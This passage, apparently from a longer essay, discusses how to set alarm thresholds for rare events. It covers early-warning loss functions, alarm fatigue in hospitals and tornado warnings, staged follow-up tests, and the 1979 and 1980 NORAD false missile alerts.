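A manager who allows 1,000 false alarms because the team has time to investigate that many is implicitly valuing one caught event at about 850 needless investigations. If the event is a catastrophe and an investigation takes ten minutes, that value is probably far too low, and the manager should hire more investigators. If the base rate is actually 1 in a million, the same limit implies a B / C of about 8,500.

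### Stating the aversion to misses

Another approach is to ask decision-makers how much they dislike misses compared with false alarms, and to put the answer into the calculation as a single number. Economists use this to look for early signs of financial crises. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, tested 89 indicators on data from 18 developed countries. They tried to predict costly booms in share and property prices rather than banking crises, partly because banking crises are relatively rare and experts disagree about what counts as one. They called a boom costly if economic growth over the following three years was at least three percentage points below its potential.

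An indicator gave a signal in any quarter when it exceeded its threshold, and the signal was correct if a costly boom began within six quarters. For each indicator, Alessi and Detken calculated:

loss = θ × share of events missed + (1 − θ) × false positive rate

The number θ (the Greek letter theta) runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value means a stronger aversion to misses. Someone who never acts misses every event and has no false alarms, so the loss is θ. Someone who always acts has a loss of 1 − θ. An indicator is useful only if it does better than both, so Alessi and Detken defined:

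usefulness = the smaller of θ and 1 − θ, minus the loss

One of the best indicators was the global private credit gap, which measures how far lending to households and firms, relative to the size of the economy, is above its trend. When θ was 0.5, it signalled in 82% of the quarters that preceded a costly boom and in 32% of the others. Its loss was therefore 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.25, and its usefulness was also 0.25. The table shows the best indicator for each θ when all 18 countries had to use the same percentile as their threshold.

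| θ | Events caught | False positive rate | Usefulness | Usefulness of a perfect indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 38% | 6% | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 38% | 6% | 0.07 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 82% | 32% | 0.14 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 32% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 88% | 41% | 0.17 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 99% | 63% | 0.07 | 0.2 |

At both ends of the table, the best indicator is hardly better than none. A policymaker who strongly dislikes false alarms does almost as well by never acting, and one who strongly dislikes misses does almost as well by always acting. An indicator therefore helps mainly at intermediate values of θ. If its threshold is set for θ = 0.5 and kept there, the credit gap is useful only when θ is between about 0.28 and 0.79.

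Part of the decline comes from the measure itself, since even a perfect indicator has a usefulness of only 0.2 when θ is 0.2 or 0.8. But the best indicators also achieve a smaller share of the maximum usefulness at those values, about 15% at 0.2 and 35% at 0.8, compared with half at 0.5. Earlier researchers divided an indicator's false positive rate by its sensitivity, which gives the inverse of the likelihood ratio, and accepted any result below 1. When θ is 0.2, some indicators with ratios as low as 0.12, which is excellent by that standard, were still of little use.

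Alessi and Detken thought that central bankers' θ was probably below 0.5, although the then-recent financial crisis might have raised it. Once a crash begins, a central bank can soften it by lowering interest rates and lending to banks. If the bank ends a boom because of a false alarm, it faces public anger. Even if the alarm was correct, critics can complain, because nobody sees the crash that would have happened.

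The results probably overstate how well the indicators work. The test period contained only 24 costly booms, so the best of the 89 indicators probably did well partly by luck. Alessi and Detken calculated trends only from data that would have been available at the time, but they chose the percentile for each threshold with hindsight. For this reason, they called the test "quasi real time" in the title of the published version, Alessi and Detken (2011), *Quasi real time early warning indicators for costly asset price boom/bust cycles*.

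#### Sarlin's correction for rare crises

Alessi and Detken's loss function compares the share of events missed with the share of harmless quarters that set off an alarm. When crises are rare, one percentage point of the second covers many more quarters than one percentage point of the first. The economist Peter Sarlin therefore proposed in 2013 that the loss function should include how often crises happen. As Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, state it:

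loss = μ × b × share of events missed + (1 − μ) × (1 − b) × false positive rate

In this formula, b is the base rate, and μ (the Greek letter mu) is the weight on one missed event, with 1 − μ the weight on one false alarm. The ratio μ / (1 − μ) is therefore B / C. The two loss functions choose the same threshold when:

θ / (1 − θ) = b / (1 − b) × μ / (1 − μ)

A θ of 0.5 gives equal weight to the miss rate and the false alarm rate, but not to individual errors. If 5% of quarters precede a crisis, one missed quarter counts 19 times as much as one false alarm. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a miss counts about 100,000 times as much. Two countries that use the same θ but have crises at different rates therefore weigh a miss against a false alarm differently.

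Alessi and Detken (2014), in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, replied that Sarlin's approach isn't robust to small changes in the preference parameter, μ, and is hard to use for policy, and they recommended keeping the simpler function. Very rare events illustrate the first problem. The detector's whole useful range, from a B / C of 1,050 to 2 million, corresponds to values of μ between about 0.999 and 0.9999995, and few people could say where in that interval their preferences lie.

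But this is mainly a problem with the scale. Decision-makers can instead say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss, and an analyst can convert the answer into μ. θ is easier to choose only because it combines the costs with the base rate, and people may disagree about either.

#### Setting the threshold before seeing the errors

Sarlin and von Schweinitz also criticise choosing the threshold that would have given the smallest loss in the past. Because there have been few crises, the chosen threshold partly fits chance features of the data and moves whenever new data arrive. A country whose risk hasn't changed could then get a warning because an analyst recalculated the threshold.

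They recommend that analysts estimate the probability of a crisis and signal whenever it exceeds the break-even probability, 1 − μ. For example, a policymaker who thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm should act at any probability above 20%. In simulations and in reconstructions of two published crisis models, thresholds fixed this way performed better on new data, on average, than thresholds optimised on past errors.

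We can't optimise a threshold on past misses for an event that has never happened, so the natural choice is to set it from preferences. But Sarlin and von Schweinitz's result assumes that the estimated probabilities are unbiased. Economists can check that assumption against dozens of past crises, but nobody can check it for an unprecedented catastrophe.

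## How people respond to alarms that are mostly false

People who have heard many false alarms may respond late or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue or the cry-wolf effect. A false alarm can therefore cause a needless response and also make people less likely to act on a true alarm. The threshold calculations so far leave out this second effect because they assume that somebody acts on every alarm.

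Carnation, a town in Washington State, lies downstream of a 200-foot dam and has a siren to warn residents if the dam fails. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, the siren gave eight false alarms in about four years. The first came in July 2020, when a crew working on the system accidentally set it off, and residents who tried to flee got stuck in traffic. The mayor says nobody joins him when he drives to the evacuation site during an alarm. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, although people might have only an hour to escape if the dam failed.

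### Compliance and reliance

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes two ways people can depend on an alarm, using terms from earlier work by Joachim Meyer. Compliance is the extent to which people act when an alarm sounds. Reliance is the extent to which they hold back when it is silent, trusting that nothing is wrong. Meyer's theory predicts that false alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance.

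An online experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, described in Nautilus, fits this prediction. Participants received forecasts for ten seasons and could spend points on protection against extreme weather. Those whose forecasts often gave false alarms spent less on protection than those with more accurate forecasts. Participants whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, with or without a warning, because they had stopped trusting forecasts of a safe season.

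*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) found that compliance and reliance are not fully separate. In the study, 32 students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in 40 of the 80 scored trials. Some students had no alarm, some had a perfect one, and the rest had one of two faulty alarms that were each right in 60% of trials. One faulty alarm caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, and the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures.

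The alarm that gave 32 false alarms never missed a failure, so students could safely ignore the gauge until it sounded. Yet even in trials when the alarm stayed silent and nothing failed, they followed the target less accurately than students with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with the other faulty alarm or no alarm. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses seemed to reduce only reliance. But each group had only about eight students, and the result may not apply to an alarm that is usually silent, because this one sounded in 80% of trials without a failure.

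Researchers have also interpreted evidence from eye movements in more than one way. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) studied people flying simulated drones. An alarm that often missed failures drew their eyes away from a surveillance task, while one that often gave false alarms made them slower to look at the system it monitored. The researchers considered this consistent with Meyer's theory. A year later, Dixon and colleagues cited the same data as possible evidence against misses and false alarms having fully separate effects, because frequent false alarms had also drawn attention away from the other tasks.

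More false alarms can help people do other work if they come with fewer misses. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots do a tracking task while an alarm helped them look for aircraft on a collision course. In one experiment the alarm made 10 misses and 10 false alarms per 80 aircraft, and in the other it made 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The pilots complied less with the second alarm but did better at tracking, and Wickens and Colcombe concluded that the extra false alarms were justified. But about half of the aircraft were real threats, so 72% of the second alarm's warnings were still true. For a rare event, the same reduction in the miss rate would add thousands of false alarms.

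### Probability matching

Under the break-even rule, people who can't check alarms should respond to all of them if the PPV is above the break-even probability, and to none if it is below. Many people instead respond about as often as alarms have proved true, so if 75% of alarms have been true, they respond to about 75% of them. Psychologists call this probability matching. In a 1995 experiment cited by Manzey and colleagues, James Bliss and others tested PPVs of 25%, 50% and 75%. Most participants matched probabilities in some way, and only about 10% responded to all alarms or none.

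Matching, or responding to the same share of alarms as are true, leads to more errors than always choosing the response that is more often right. If 30% of alarms are true and both kinds of error are equally bad, a person who ignores every alarm is right 70% of the time. One who responds to a random 30% of alarms is right about 30% of the true alarms and 70% of the false ones, which is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 58%, of all alarms.

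Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of PPVs. Their 56 students supervised a simulated chemical plant with an alarm meant to detect faulty containers of product. The alarm sounded for 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones. The researchers varied how many containers were faulty to give different groups PPVs of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The students practised with the alarm and were then told exactly how often it was right. They gained two points for each correct decision and lost two for each wrong one, so the break-even probability was 50%.

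The average response rates looked like probability matching when the PPV was 50% or lower. In the last block of trials, the group with a PPV of 10% responded to about 16% of alarms. But individual students differed widely. Of the 35 students with a PPV of 50% or lower, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 3 responded to nearly all of them, and 16 responded to some. The students who responded to some alarms tended to respond more often than probability matching would predict. They responded to 20% of alarms when 10% were true, and to 66% when half were true. These percentages are rough because each comes from only four to seven people.

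An average response rate is a poor guide to whether someone will respond to a true alarm. If one operator responds to every alarm and three respond to none, a quarter of alarms get a response, but whether a true alarm gets one depends on who is on duty.

Ignoring alarms was often sensible in this experiment. With a PPV of 10% and equal penalties for misses and needless responses, a student who ignored every alarm made the right decision 90% of the time. The groups with low PPVs also got more done on a second task, ordering supplies for the plant. The experiment can't show how operators guarding against a catastrophe would respond, because for them one miss may do as much harm as thousands of needless responses.

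The lowest PPV that Manzey and colleagues tested was 10%, about a hundred times higher than that of the detector in the first table, so their results can't show how people respond when only 1 alarm in 1,000 is true. People may also slow down before they stop responding. Manzey and colleagues cite another experiment from 1995, by Getty and others, in which most responses were quick at PPVs of 39% or more but slow at 25%. The students in the plant simulation ignored far fewer alarms when they could check them against other information, although the effect depended on how busy they were.

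### Whether an unreliable alarm is worse than none

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated that an automated aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is likely to do more harm than good. They used 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, between people working with imperfect aids and people working without them. They scored each comparison by whether the aid made performance significantly better or worse, and fitted a line to the scores. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, report that the line crossed from harm to benefit at 70% reliability, with a 95% interval from 63% to 77%.

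The 70% reliability figure refers to accuracy, the share of all cases that the aid classifies correctly, not to the share of alarms that are true. For a rare event, even an aid that never raises an alarm is almost 100% accurate.

Rein and colleagues assessed a program that predicts up to 20 minutes ahead whether aircraft will come too close to each other. The US Federal Aviation Administration wanted to know whether the program was accurate enough to show to more air traffic controllers. The researchers calculated its reliability in two ways from the same predictions. Its reliability was above the level needed when they counted as successes a large set of aircraft pairs that never came too close and for which the program gave no warning, but below that level when they did not count them.

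Rein and colleagues also repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, accounting for how much each aid had helped or hurt. They now estimated that aids went from harmful to helpful at a PPV of 65%, but the 95% interval ran from 39% to 72%. They found no statistically reliable relationship between an aid's PPV and how much it helped. In a visual search experiment, 23% of one aid's alarms were true, yet people did much better with it than without it. In a drone experiment, 94% of an aid's alarms were true, but it missed a third of the events and people did worse with it.

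All the harmful effects in the new analysis came from two studies with very similar tasks, both by the same research group. Without those studies, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossover point. The harm also appeared only when participants did the task alongside a more important one. This is some reason to worry that a poor alarm will distract a busy operator, but it does not establish a minimum PPV.

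### Alarms in intensive care

UCSF's *Hospital Logs Staggering 2.5 Million Alarms in Just a Month* describes a study in which the nursing researcher Barbara Drew and her team at the University of California, San Francisco recorded 2,558,760 alarms from the monitors of 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days. Most alarms appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. GE Healthcare, which made the monitors, funded the study.

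Drew's team checked 12,671 arrhythmia alarms, which signal abnormal heart rhythms, and found that 88.8% were false. UCSF's press release gives that figure for all 1,154,201 arrhythmia alarms, but the team checked only about 1% of them. The checked alarms were all those of six types that the hospital had set to make a sound, not a random sample. A single patient, whose heart signal was too weak in most of the monitor's leads, accounted for 5,725 of the checked alarms. Even if every one of that patient's alarms was false, about 80% of the others were false too.

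The share of false alarms varied greatly by type. About 32% of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping, were false, compared with 97% of those for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow rhythm. A nurse who concludes from the slow-rhythm alarms that nearly all alarms are false could misjudge the most dangerous ones.

Many true alarms didn't call for treatment either. The team confirmed 502 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, an abnormally fast rhythm, but 334 came from a patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Of the other 168, only 12 lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend drug treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

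Some of the alarms could have been avoided without making the monitors worse at detecting new problems. One patient had a persistent irregular heart rhythm that the staff already knew about, but nobody had adjusted the settings for that patient, so the rhythm kept setting off alarms. Together with other alarms, these averaged 211 an hour over six days.

Drew's team counted alarms but did not measure how often nurses responded to them. Some of the evidence that alarm fatigue can kill comes from individual cases. In one case that the press reported in 2010, a patient's heart stopped after several low-heart-rate alarms, and none of the staff on duty remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death.

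Such a case shows that alarm fatigue can be dangerous, but not how many patients would live if there were fewer alarms. To estimate that, researchers would have to reduce alarms in some units and compare patients' outcomes with those in other units. They would need many patients, because only 17 of the 461 in Drew's study had a cardiac or respiratory arrest during the month. Counting alarms isn't enough, because a hospital can always reduce them by setting thresholds so high that the monitors miss emergencies.

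### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. The share varies from place to place, so researchers can study whether people in areas with more false alarms take warnings less seriously.

Simmons and Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). After adjusting for other differences, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false alarm ratio. A rise of one standard deviation in the ratio increased expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. Longer warning times reduced casualties by about as much as false alarms increased them. Simmons and Sutter therefore thought that the National Weather Service could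 not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

This is indirect evidence of a cry-wolf effect, because casualty records don't show who heard a warning or what they did. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) conducted 804 telephone interviews after 17 tornadoes or warnings between 2008 and 2010, each within about a month of the event. They estimated that people in counties with a false alarm ratio ten percentage points higher had about 39% lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing.

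This result deserves the caution that Trainor and colleagues urged. Only 11% of the sampled households took part, and 31% of the respondents were over 65, compared with 13% of the counties' residents. More importantly, everyone interviewed about the same event lived in the same county and had the same false alarm ratio. The 804 interviews therefore include at most 17 different ratios, and something else about those counties could explain the pattern.

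Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States across four surveys and found that neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings issued there predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to protect themselves. Lim and colleagues concluded that fears of a complacent public may be exaggerated.

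Both groups of researchers found that residents have little idea how often warnings are false. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 ("never") to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although most of the counties had a false alarm ratio above 50%. Nobody announces afterwards that a warning was false, and people disagree about what "false alarm" means. About 41% of respondents described it as a forecast event that didn't happen, and 35% as a warning given without good reason. Someone using the second definition might see a storm pass without a tornado and still think the warning was justified.

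This makes it harder to explain why, in Trainor and colleagues' data, the actual false alarm ratio predicted behaviour but people's own estimates of it did not. Perhaps people become less responsive after false alarms without keeping count of them. Or perhaps the ratio is related to some other difference between counties, such as how violent their storms usually are.

Surveys and comparisons of casualties may also disagree because they measure different things. Deaths depend on the few people in a tornado's path, and a small drop in sheltering among those in weak buildings could raise casualties without being noticeable in a survey. A survey of one region may contain too little variation in the false alarm ratio to reveal a nationwide effect. Researchers who compare casualties can mistake the effects of other local differences for an effect of false alarms if they don't adjust for those differences.

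Controlled experiments avoid such local differences. In 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn reported an experiment in which participants used temperature forecasts and advice from a decision aid to decide whether to salt a town's roads. The researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but slightly reducing the rate made no significant difference. This suggests that a cry-wolf effect exists, but that modest improvements in a warning system may not change behaviour much. However, the participants were risking points rather than their lives.

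### Searching for rare targets

A person who responds to every alarm can still fail to recognise the true one. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools, a task similar to checking X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1 in 100 did.

Reviewing mostly false alarms is the same kind of task. If the detector in the first table catches 95% of events and its reviewers overlook 30% of the true alarms, together they catch only about 67%. The real figure may be even lower, because only about 1 in 1,050 of the detector's alarms is true, and the tools in Wolfe's images were much more common than that.

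### Collision warnings

A driver may have only seconds to respond to an alarm, whereas a reviewer can take more time. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm effectiveness in driver-centered collision-warning systems*, pointed out that the base-rate problem also affects collision warnings. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 encounters with vehicles ahead is a real emergency. If a warning system catches 99% of emergencies and gives a false alarm in 1 in 1,000 harmless encounters, about 9% of its alarms are true.

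That is well below the 25% PPV at which Getty's participants responded slowly. To reach a PPV of 39%, at which they still responded quickly, the system could give a false alarm in only about 1 in 6,500 harmless encounters. A driver who pauses to check whether the danger is real may lose the time the warning was meant to provide.

Experiments can make driver-warning systems look better than they would be on the road, because danger is more common in the experiment. In one driving experiment that Rein and colleagues analysed, a warning aid clearly improved performance, and 56% of its alarms were true. The published error rates imply that danger was present in about 37% of cases. If danger were present in only 1 case in 10,000, the same error rates would mean that only about 1 alarm in 4,700 was true.

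### Choosing a threshold when people ignore alarms

Let r be the share of alarms that people respond to. If they can't tell true alarms from false ones, then:

net benefit = r × (true alarms − false alarms × C / B)

The earlier threshold calculations assumed that r is 1. If r is lower but stays the same at every threshold, the net benefit falls but the best threshold doesn't change. A stricter threshold helps only if people respond to a larger share of alarms when more of them are true.

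This example uses the same indicator as before. True events score an average of three standard deviations above harmless cases, the base rate is 1 in 100,000, and B is 10,000 times C. If people respond to every alarm, the net benefit at the best threshold equals the benefit of about 6.5 true alarms per million cases.

If people match probabilities instead, the share of alarms they respond to, r, equals the PPV, which is 0.07% at that threshold. They would respond to about 8 of the 11,700 alarms per million cases, and the net benefit would fall to about 0.004. Raising the threshold makes them respond to a larger share of alarms but leaves fewer true alarms to respond to. The table shows the best threshold for this and four other response patterns.

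| How people respond | Best threshold | Events that raise an alarm | Events that get a response | PPV | Net benefit per million cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To every alarm | 2.27 | 77% | 77% | 0.07% | 6.5 |
| To a random fifth of alarms, whatever the PPV | 2.27 | 77% | 15% | 0.07% | 1.3 |
| To every alarm if the PPV is at least 10%, otherwise to none | 4.29 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.98 |
| To every alarm if the PPV is at least 50%, otherwise to none | 5.08 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 50% | 0.19 |
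| To a share of alarms equal to the PPV | 4.69 | 4.5% | 1.1% | 25% | 0.11 |

With probability matching, the best threshold raises an alarm for only 4.5% of events, and people respond to a quarter of those alarms. The net benefit is less than a fiftieth of what it would be if people responded to every alarm. An organisation would get the same net benefit if it kept the original threshold and guaranteed a response to about 1 alarm in 57, chosen at random.

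None of these experiments tested PPVs as low as 0.07%, so nobody knows which row best matches how real operators would behave. In Manzey's experiment, the students who responded to some alarms did so more often than probability matching predicts, which would reduce the loss. People can also do better than the formula if they can tell which alarms are true. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, students who could read the gauge themselves agreed with 93% of true alarms but only 35% of false ones.

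The loss could also be larger, because people may watch less carefully once they have an indicator. Suppose the staff would notice 10% of events without an indicator, or 1 event per million cases. If they stop watching and respond to alarms by probability matching, they are worse off than without the indicator, because they gain a net benefit of 0.11 but lose the 1 event they would have caught.

A guaranteed response can therefore be worth much more than a stricter threshold. The net benefit of 6.5 already includes the cost of responding to about 11,700 false alarms per million cases. It exceeds the net benefit of the best threshold under probability matching by about 6.4 true alarms, each worth 10,000 needless responses. The organisation could spend up to the cost of another 64,000 needless responses per million cases on extra staff, training and checks that people are responding before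 the stricter threshold became the better choice.

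## Checking an alarm in stages before acting

An organisation can respond to every alarm, even when almost all of them are false, if the first response is only a check that takes little time or money. In staged checking, this first check is a sensitive test that screens every case, and a more specific test then examines only the cases it flags. People take the most disruptive action, such as an evacuation, only when every test flags the case.

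### What a follow-up test adds

Suppose a follow-up test checks each alarm from the detector in the first table. The test has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.001, and its errors are unrelated to the detector's. The next table shows how many of a million cases remain after each stage.

| | True events | Harmless cases | Share that are true events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
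| Flagged by the detector | 9.5 | about 10,000 | 0.095% |
| Flagged by both | 8.6 | about 10 | 46% |

Likelihood ratios give the same answer. The detector's ratio is 95 and the follow-up test's is 900. If their errors are independent, the ratios multiply, so alarms from both raise the odds 85,500-fold, from about 1 to 100,000 to about 0.86 to 1.

Neither test does nearly as well alone. If the follow-up test screened all million cases, it would raise 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, for a PPV of 0.9%. If each follow-up takes a person ten minutes, checking every case would also take about 167,000 hours, compared with about 1,700 for only the flagged cases.

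Adding the follow-up test catches many more events than raising the detector's threshold, because the second test provides new information about each case. The two tests together catch 86% of events and leave 10 false alarms per million cases. If the detector's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold strict enough to leave that few false alarms would catch about 38%.

### Added misses and delay

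Both tests must flag an event before the operator responds, so the overall sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. Per million cases, the follow-up test misses almost one more event than the detector alone and avoids about 9,990 needless responses. Ignoring the cost of the checks, the follow-up test is worthwhile only if B, the gain from a timely response, is less than about 10,500 times C, the cost of a needless one. If B is larger, the operator should act on the detector's alarms directly, because a case that the follow-up test has cleared still has a 1 in 10,500 chance of being an event.

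More stages lose more events. If five independent stages each catch 90% of the events that reach them, only 59% get through all five.

Checking also takes time, and a late response may achieve less. In Carnation, the town below the dam, a half-hour inspection could use up half the time residents have to escape. Organisations can limit the harm from this delay by taking cheap, reversible precautions while they check.

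### When the tests err together

The PPV of 46% holds only if the follow-up test is no more likely to misfire on the detector's false alarms than on other harmless cases. If it misfires on 5% of the detector's false alarms, 500 remain and the PPV falls to 1.7%. The follow-up test's likelihood ratio for flagged cases is then 0.9 / 0.05, or 18, instead of 900.

The test's developer could still truthfully report a false positive rate of 0.001. At that rate, the test wrongly flags about 1,000 of every million harmless cases, and 500 of those could easily be among the detector's 10,000 false alarms. The detector's false alarms are often the harmless cases that look most like real events, so they are also the most likely to set off another test.

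Related errors have much less effect on sensitivity. If one test catches 95% of events and the other catches 90%, the share that both catch must be between 85% and 90%, however their errors are related.

Two tests have independent errors when a harmless case that sets off the first is no more likely than other harmless cases to set off the second. Repeating the same test removes only random errors. Using tests that measure different things works better, provided they don't share a faulty part, such as a computer that processes both results.

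An operator can measure the follow-up test's false positive rate on flagged cases directly, by running the test on cases the detector has flagged. These are plentiful, since the detector produces 3,000 false alarms in 300,000 cases. If the follow-up test clears all 3,000, then by the rule of three its false positive rate on such cases is probably below 1 in 1,000.

### Graded alarms

An ordinary alarm is either on or off. A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, also shows how likely a real problem is, for example with a yellow or red light, so people can decide which alarms to check first.

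At a threshold of 2.27 standard deviations, the indicator with normally distributed scores from the earlier sections gives 7.7 true alarms and about 11,700 false ones per million cases. If alarms with scores above 4 are red and the rest are yellow, 4.8% of red alarms are true, compared with 0.05% of yellow ones. But only 1.6 of the 7.7 true alarms are red, so a team that checked only red alarms would miss most of the events the indicator had detected.

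Clark and Bustamante (2008), in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, tested graded alarms on 40 students in a flight simulation. The students kept the aircraft level and managed its fuel while an alarm monitored the engines. When it sounded, they could ignore it or acknowledge it to get more information about the engines. The probability of a malfunction was 10% for some students and 90% for others.

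Students with the graded alarm made more accurate decisions than those with an on-off alarm, especially when malfunctions were less common. Both groups were equally inclined to acknowledge alarms overall, so the improvement came from better choices about which alarms to check. But each combination of alarm type and malfunction rate had only about ten students, and even the lower malfunction rate was far higher than the rate of a rare catastrophe.

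### Requiring several signals, or waiting

Some computer security teams act only after a user has set off a certain number of alarms, which researchers call an m-strike policy. Suppose the detector checks each of a million users three times, and 10 of them are intruders. If its errors are independent, it will flag 8.6 intruders and 1 harmless user on all three checks, for a PPV of 90%.

Users' habits make this unrealistic. If half of the detector's false alarms come from people whose unusual but harmless work sets it off every time, about 5,000 of these people will also have three alarms. The PPV is then 0.17%, and requiring more alarms hardly improves it.

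Strikes also need to expire. With weekly checks and a false positive rate of 1%, about 1.5% of harmless users will get at least three false alarms within a year, even if every error is independent. That is about 15,000 of the million users, more than the 10,000 that a single check would flag.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes that the operator instead wait for a calculated time after an alarm before acting. Waiting helps because later readings can change the odds. After one alarm, the chance that a user is an intruder is about 1 in 1,050. If errors on successive checks are independent, a second alarm on the next check would raise that chance to about 1 in 12, and no alarm would lower it to about 1 in 21,000.

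Waiting gives an intruder time to do damage. If the chance of an intruder is 1 in 1,050, the average damage from waiting an hour is about a thousandth of what an intruder does in that time. That may be much less than the harm from locking out a legitimate user, unless an intruder could destroy the whole system within minutes.

The researchers calculated the best waiting time with dynamic programming, a method for optimising a series of decisions. Because the resulting policy is hard to apply in many situations, they also derived a simpler "myopic" policy, which looks only a short step ahead. In their simulations, the myopic policy outperformed m-strike policies and other common rules. Simulations can't show how well it would work against intruders who know about the waiting time and act quickly.

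### Missile warnings in 1979 and 1980

During the Cold War, the United States checked signs of a nuclear attack in stages. A needless counterattack could have started a nuclear war, so the break-even probability for launching one was very high. In the earlier notation, q, the chance that a needless response causes the loss, was close to 1. Leaving aside deterrence and the direct cost of a launch, the break-even probability is then 1 / (1 + e), where e is the share of the harm from a real attack that a counterattack would prevent. This is 50% even if a counterattack would prevent all of that harm, and 91% if it would prevent a tenth.

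Starting the engines of bombers so that they could escape an attack cost far less, so much weaker evidence could justify it.

#### The sequence of conferences

Satellites detected the heat of missile engines, and radars on the ground then tracked the missiles in flight. A harmless source of heat might trigger a satellite warning but would be unlikely to cause a false radar detection as well. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) analysed the data and sent its results to three other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers. If the data were threatening or ambiguous, officers at the command posts held up to three kinds of conference, each involving more senior people than the last.

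The table uses counts from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated the false alarms.

| Conference | Participants | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, for routine events | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display, for possible threats | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
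| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | 0 |

GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, counts a fifth threat assessment conference, on June 6, 1980. None of the five involved an attack. In one case, a falling rocket body looked like a missile launch on radar. In another, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines as a training exercise. The other three began in NORAD's own computer system.

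#### November 1979

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's computers showed a massive Soviet attack. Press reports said that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports instead that software simulating an attack during a computer test transferred its data to the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how this happened.

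Ten fighters and the president's command plane for nuclear war took off, without the president aboard. Within minutes, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers had checked the raw satellite data and contacted the radar stations, and neither showed an attack. The check worked because the simulated data had not affected the sensors.

The officers also had reason to doubt the display. Tensions with the Soviet Union were low, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports some scepticism from the beginning. In a crisis, officers would have thought an attack more likely before they saw the display, and the same false data might have convinced more of them.

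#### June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, a display at SAC showed two missiles coming from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared but later showed missiles coming from Soviet territory. The Pentagon's command post then received a warning of missiles launched from submarines.

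Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference automatically started other precautions, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed there was no attack. Moving to a later stage can therefore cause needless actions even when people do it only to share information.

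Investigators blamed a faulty chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages. NORAD constantly tested its communication lines by sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. SAC had one display of submarine launches that used data directly from the sensors and another that used NORAD's analysis, and only the one using NORAD's analysis showed an attack.

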